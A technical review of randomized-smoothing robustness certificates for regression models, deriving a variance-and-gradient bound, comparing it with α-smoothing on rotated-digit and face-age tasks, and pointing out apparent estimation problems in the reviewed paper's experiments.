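When the output is a number, there is no winning class and so no p. One solution is to classify each output as acceptable or not. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) accept any output within the tolerance of the model's prediction on the clean input, and estimate the probability p_A that a noisy copy of the input gives an acceptable output. The smoothed model sorts n outputs, drops a share α from each end (α is not a failure probability here) and averages the rest. If p_A is 0.9 and the model trims 20% from each end of 50 outputs, the trimmed mean is acceptable with probability 0.99.

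The radius of α-smoothing is σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the share of outputs that must be acceptable for the trimmed mean to be acceptable with a chosen probability P. At P = 0.5, the base model's own certificate reduces to the standard radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). *RS-Reg*, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, used a plain average and assumed bounded outputs, because a single extreme output can shift an average by any amount.

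An acceptance probability depends only on whether each output falls inside the accepted region, not on how far outside it lies. Zhang and Frank instead use the variance C of the outputs under noise. The spread must be limited because f could otherwise take enormous values in a rare region that the attack makes slightly more likely. The mean adds no information when outputs are unbounded, because adding a constant to f shifts g by the same amount everywhere.

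### The worst function for a given variance

Let δ be the attacker's shift, with length R, and let w(v) = exp(δ·v/σ² − R²/(2σ²)) − 1. This is the ratio of shifted to original noise density, minus 1. The output then moves by

g(x+δ) − g(x) = E[ f(x+v) w(v) ].

To find the largest possible movement, Zhang and Frank add the variance limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ and maximize

E[ f w ] − λ( E[(f − g)²] − C ).

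Setting the derivative with respect to f at each noise vector to zero gives w − 2λ(f − g) = 0. The worst regressor is therefore g plus a multiple of the ratio w, and w grows exponentially in the direction of the attack. In classification, f could only be 0 or 1, so w determined the boundary of a half-space instead.

The average of w² is exp(R²/σ²) − 1. Scaling the function until its variance equals C gives a largest movement of √(C(exp(R²/σ²) − 1)), and setting this equal to ε gives the radius

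R = σ√( ln(1 + ε²/C) ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same bound in one line. For C = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the radius is 0.472.

### Adding the gradient

Let G be the length of the gradient of g at x. Under noise, the output of f splits into a part that is linear in v and a remainder. By Stein's lemma, the linear part has variance σ²G². So σ²G² is at most C, and it equals C only if f is linear.

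The function w splits in the same way, into a linear part with variance R²/σ² and a remainder with variance exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ². A linear part multiplied by a remainder averages to zero, so the two contributions add up separately. The linear part moves the output by at most RG, when the attack runs along the gradient or directly against it. The remainder of f has only the variance C − σ²G² left. The worst movement is therefore

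√(C − σ²G²) · √( exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ² ) + RG.

It increases with R, so bisection finds the R at which it equals ε. As in classification, an ℓ2 radius depends on the gradient only through its length. The table gives the radii for C = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, where G can be at most 1.

| Gradient norm G | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.795 |
| 0.5 | 0.574 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 |
| 0.945 | 0.472 |
| 1 | 0.500 |
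| not measured | 0.472 |

In regression, measuring the gradient enlarges the radius even when the gradient is as large as possible. In classification, the largest gradient gives only the standard radius, because the half-space is both the steepest classifier and the worst case. In regression, the steepest function is linear, but the worst case is exponential. If G = 1, f must be linear, so the output moves by exactly R and reaches the tolerance at R = 0.5. The radius stays the same only when G = 0.945, the gradient of the exponential function.

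The relative gain is large only when the spread of the outputs, √C, is much larger than the tolerance ε. At ε = 0.1√C, a zero gradient raises the radius from 0.10σ to 0.37σ, but at ε = 3√C it adds only 5%. A zero gradient never adds more than about 0.34σ, which is less than the 0.46σ possible in classification.

### Which bound on the gradient is safe

For a fixed G, the worst movement grows with C, so the certificate needs an upper confidence bound on the variance. For a fixed C, the worst movement first rises and then falls as G increases, so an upper bound on the gradient, which is safe in classification, can give too large a radius here. For example, if ε = 3√C and the true gradient is half its maximum, the radius is about 1.5σ, but using the maximum in the formula would give 3σ.

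Zhang and Frank compute a two-sided interval for G and use whichever value in it gives the smallest radius. If the interval contains the worst G, they get the same radius as from the variance alone. They split the failure probability equally between C and G.

To estimate G², they multiply each noise vector by its output and average the dot products over all pairs of distinct vectors. This uses the samples about as efficiently as the two-average estimator of Mohapatra and colleagues. The confidence intervals assume normally distributed estimates, which is only approximately true for a finite sample. The Clopper–Pearson bound has no equivalent here, because the outputs are not counts. They list the lack of a strict guarantee as a limitation.

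The published formula multiplies each noise vector by the raw output. Subtracting the mean output first can greatly reduce the sampling error, just as subtracting 1/2 does for a classifier. Without this subtraction, the error in G² is proportional to the average squared output, which is about 800 times the variance for an age near 28 with a variance near 1.

One of the paper's checks appears to show this problem. For a face image with σ = 0.06, the paper reports C = 0.971 and G = 27.73 from 10,000 noisy copies. These values give σ²G² = 2.77, which is impossible because σ²G² cannot exceed C. With uncentred outputs, the standard error of σ²G² would be about 12, so the reported gradient is probably noise. The radius given for this image, 0.1088, equals the radius from the variance alone.

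### Outputs with known limits

Many outputs have a known range, such as −180° to 180°. If f must stay between −M and M, the mean E of its outputs matters because it determines how much room f has above and below. The worst function is still an exponential minus a straight line, but cut off wherever it would leave the range. It has no closed form, so a numerical search finds the three multipliers that fix the mean, variance and gradient, and a bisection then finds R.

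A classifier with outputs 0 and 1 shows how much limits on the output improve the certificate. When its average output p is 0.8, its variance is 0.16, and the average has to fall by 0.3 before the majority class changes. The variance formula gives a radius of 0.67σ, whereas the standard certificate gives 0.84σ because it rules out functions with values below 0 or above 1. If the variance is as large as the limits allow, the worst-case function takes only the two extreme values, and the regression problem becomes the classification problem.

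The paper's printed algorithms check only attacks that raise the output. If the mean is near the upper limit, f has more room to fall than to rise, so lowering the output can be the stronger attack. A valid certificate requires running the calculation in both directions and keeping the smaller radius.

### Tests on rotated digits

Zhang and Frank first tested their certificate on three simple functions of two variables, where they could compute the true radius numerically. With 5,000 noisy copies and the best noise level for each method, it gave larger average radii than α-smoothing in all six settings, though each average covers only ten points. The gain ranged from 8% on a quadratic bowl to 141% on a function with two plateaus. No certificate exceeded the true radius.

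In the main experiment, a network predicts the angle of a rotated MNIST digit. The network has about 50,000 parameters and a mean error of 4.5° on clean test images. The tolerance is 10°. Each method used 10,000 noisy copies of each of 100 images (ten per digit). The table gives the average certified ℓ2 radius at each noise level. The gradient and variance rows use the version with output limits.

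| σ | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance and gradient | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0.081 | 0.156 | 0.207 |
| Variance alone | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.064 |
| α-smoothing | 0.120 | 0.049 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| Implied spread of outputs | 3° | 20° | 55° | 84° | 117° |

The last row is a rough calculation of the output standard deviation that would produce the variance-only radius in the formula for unbounded outputs.

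With each method at its best noise level and 90% confidence, the gradient certificate reached 0.210, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing and 0.090 for the variance alone. It was larger than the α-smoothing certificate on 94 of the 100 images, including six that α-smoothing could not certify. For α-smoothing, the 90% is the probability that a prediction on an attacked input is acceptable, whereas for the gradient certificate it is the confidence that the radius is valid.

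The best result comes from σ = 0.75, where the outputs have a standard deviation above the 104° expected of angles drawn uniformly from the full circle. At this noise level, the network probably no longer recognizes the rotation, and the average output is stable because it barely depends on the image. The radius supports this reading, because if the true gradient were zero, the paper's interval formula would limit G to about 11% of its maximum, which gives a radius of about 0.21.

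That would make the certificate valid but of little use, because a model that returns the same angle for every image also has an unlimited radius. The paper does report high accuracy at this noise level, with 95% of images certified at radius 0.15 and correct to within 10°, compared with 39% for α-smoothing and 2% for the variance alone. But the average errors at σ = 0.75 are about 4°, close to those of the unsmoothed network. An average over outputs this scattered is very unlikely to be so accurate, so the experiment may have scored the clean predictions. The appendix calls the scored value both the clean prediction and the smoothed output.

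Training probably contributes to the collapse, because the digit network was trained without added noise, whereas Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images so that they would still work under smoothing. At σ = 0.06, where the network still works, α-smoothing gave the largest average radius. The gradient could hardly help there, because the estimator's error with uncentred outputs is typically about ten times the largest possible value of G². Among noise levels where the outputs still carry much information, the gradient gave the clearest gain at equal noise at σ = 0.12, raising the average radius from 0.058 to 0.068.

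Zhang and Frank also attacked the smoothed model at σ = 0.5, using 50,000 noisy copies to compute each baseline prediction. The attack found no violation within a distance of 5 on 18 images. On the other 82, the distance to the violation averaged 3.4 times the certified radius. On two images, the attack found a violation inside the certified radius, at 39% and 65% of that radius.

The paper attributes these two failures to sampling error, which its 95% confidence level allows. But sampling error usually changes a variance estimate from 10,000 copies by only a few percent, too little to make a radius 2.6 times too large. Another possible cause is that the attack averaged the angles around the circle, whereas the certificate covers their arithmetic mean. For example, outputs of 175° and −175° average to 180° around the circle, but their arithmetic mean is 0°.

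### Faces and larger images

The second task is to estimate a person's age from a face, which avoids the problem with angles. Zhang and Frank used 100 images of 64 × 64 pixels, a pretrained model, 5,000 noisy copies and a tolerance of six years. The average radii at σ = 0.75 were 2.15 with the gradient, 1.65 with the variance alone and 0.82 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing on 59 of the images. The variance alone therefore doubled the average radius, partly because α-smoothing requires outputs close to the clean prediction, and strong noise can shift all the outputs away from that prediction together.

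The average gain from the gradient, 0.50 or 0.67σ, is harder to explain, because a small gradient can add at most about 0.34σ in the unbounded formula and 0.46σ in classification. A larger gain requires a gradient close to its maximum, meaning that the model's output is almost linear in the noise. At the average radii in this experiment, the gradient would have to reach about 99% of its maximum. With uncentred outputs and 5,000 copies, the estimator could not establish that the gradient was this large. Larger noise made the smoothed predictions less accurate, and the unsmoothed model already had an average error of 6.7 years.

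These experiments don't show whether the gain carries over to images of ImageNet size, but the effect of estimation error can be calculated. If the certifier first subtracts the mean output and the true gradient is zero, the paper's interval at 90% confidence gives an upper bound on σ²G²/C of about 3.9√d/N, where d is the number of colour values and N is the number of noisy copies. The table converts this bound into radii for two tolerances.

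| Input and copies | Bound on G, share of maximum | Radius at ε = 0.1√C | Radius at ε = 0.5√C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance alone | – | 0.10σ | 0.47σ |
| MNIST, 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.31σ | 0.74σ |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.29σ | 0.72σ |
| ImageNet, 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.19σ | 0.61σ |
| ImageNet, 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.30σ | 0.73σ |
| Exact zero gradient | 0 | 0.37σ | 0.80σ |

Image size is therefore not prohibitive, since an ImageNet-sized input keeps most of the gain with 100,000 copies, the usual number for a classification certificate. This calculation is more lenient than the classifier calculation, where the bound held for every base classifier with a failure probability of 0.001. Using that failure probability in the normal approximation lowers the ImageNet radius with 10,000 copies from 0.19σ to about 0.16σ at the tighter tolerance.

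These figures require centring the outputs. For the face image with a mean output of 28 and a variance near 1, the uncentred estimator would need about 800 times as many copies to reach the same accuracy. A certifier could estimate the mean from a small separate batch and subtract it, which would keep the main samples independent.

The size of real gradients is still unknown. The ratio σ²G²/C is the share of the output's variance that a linear function of the noise explains. This ratio could be small for a deep network under strong noise, which would favour the certificate, but it also falls towards zero when the noise destroys the image content. An experiment to distinguish these cases would need to use a regressor trained on noisy images and measure the accuracy of its smoothed predictions at the same σ used to compute the radii.
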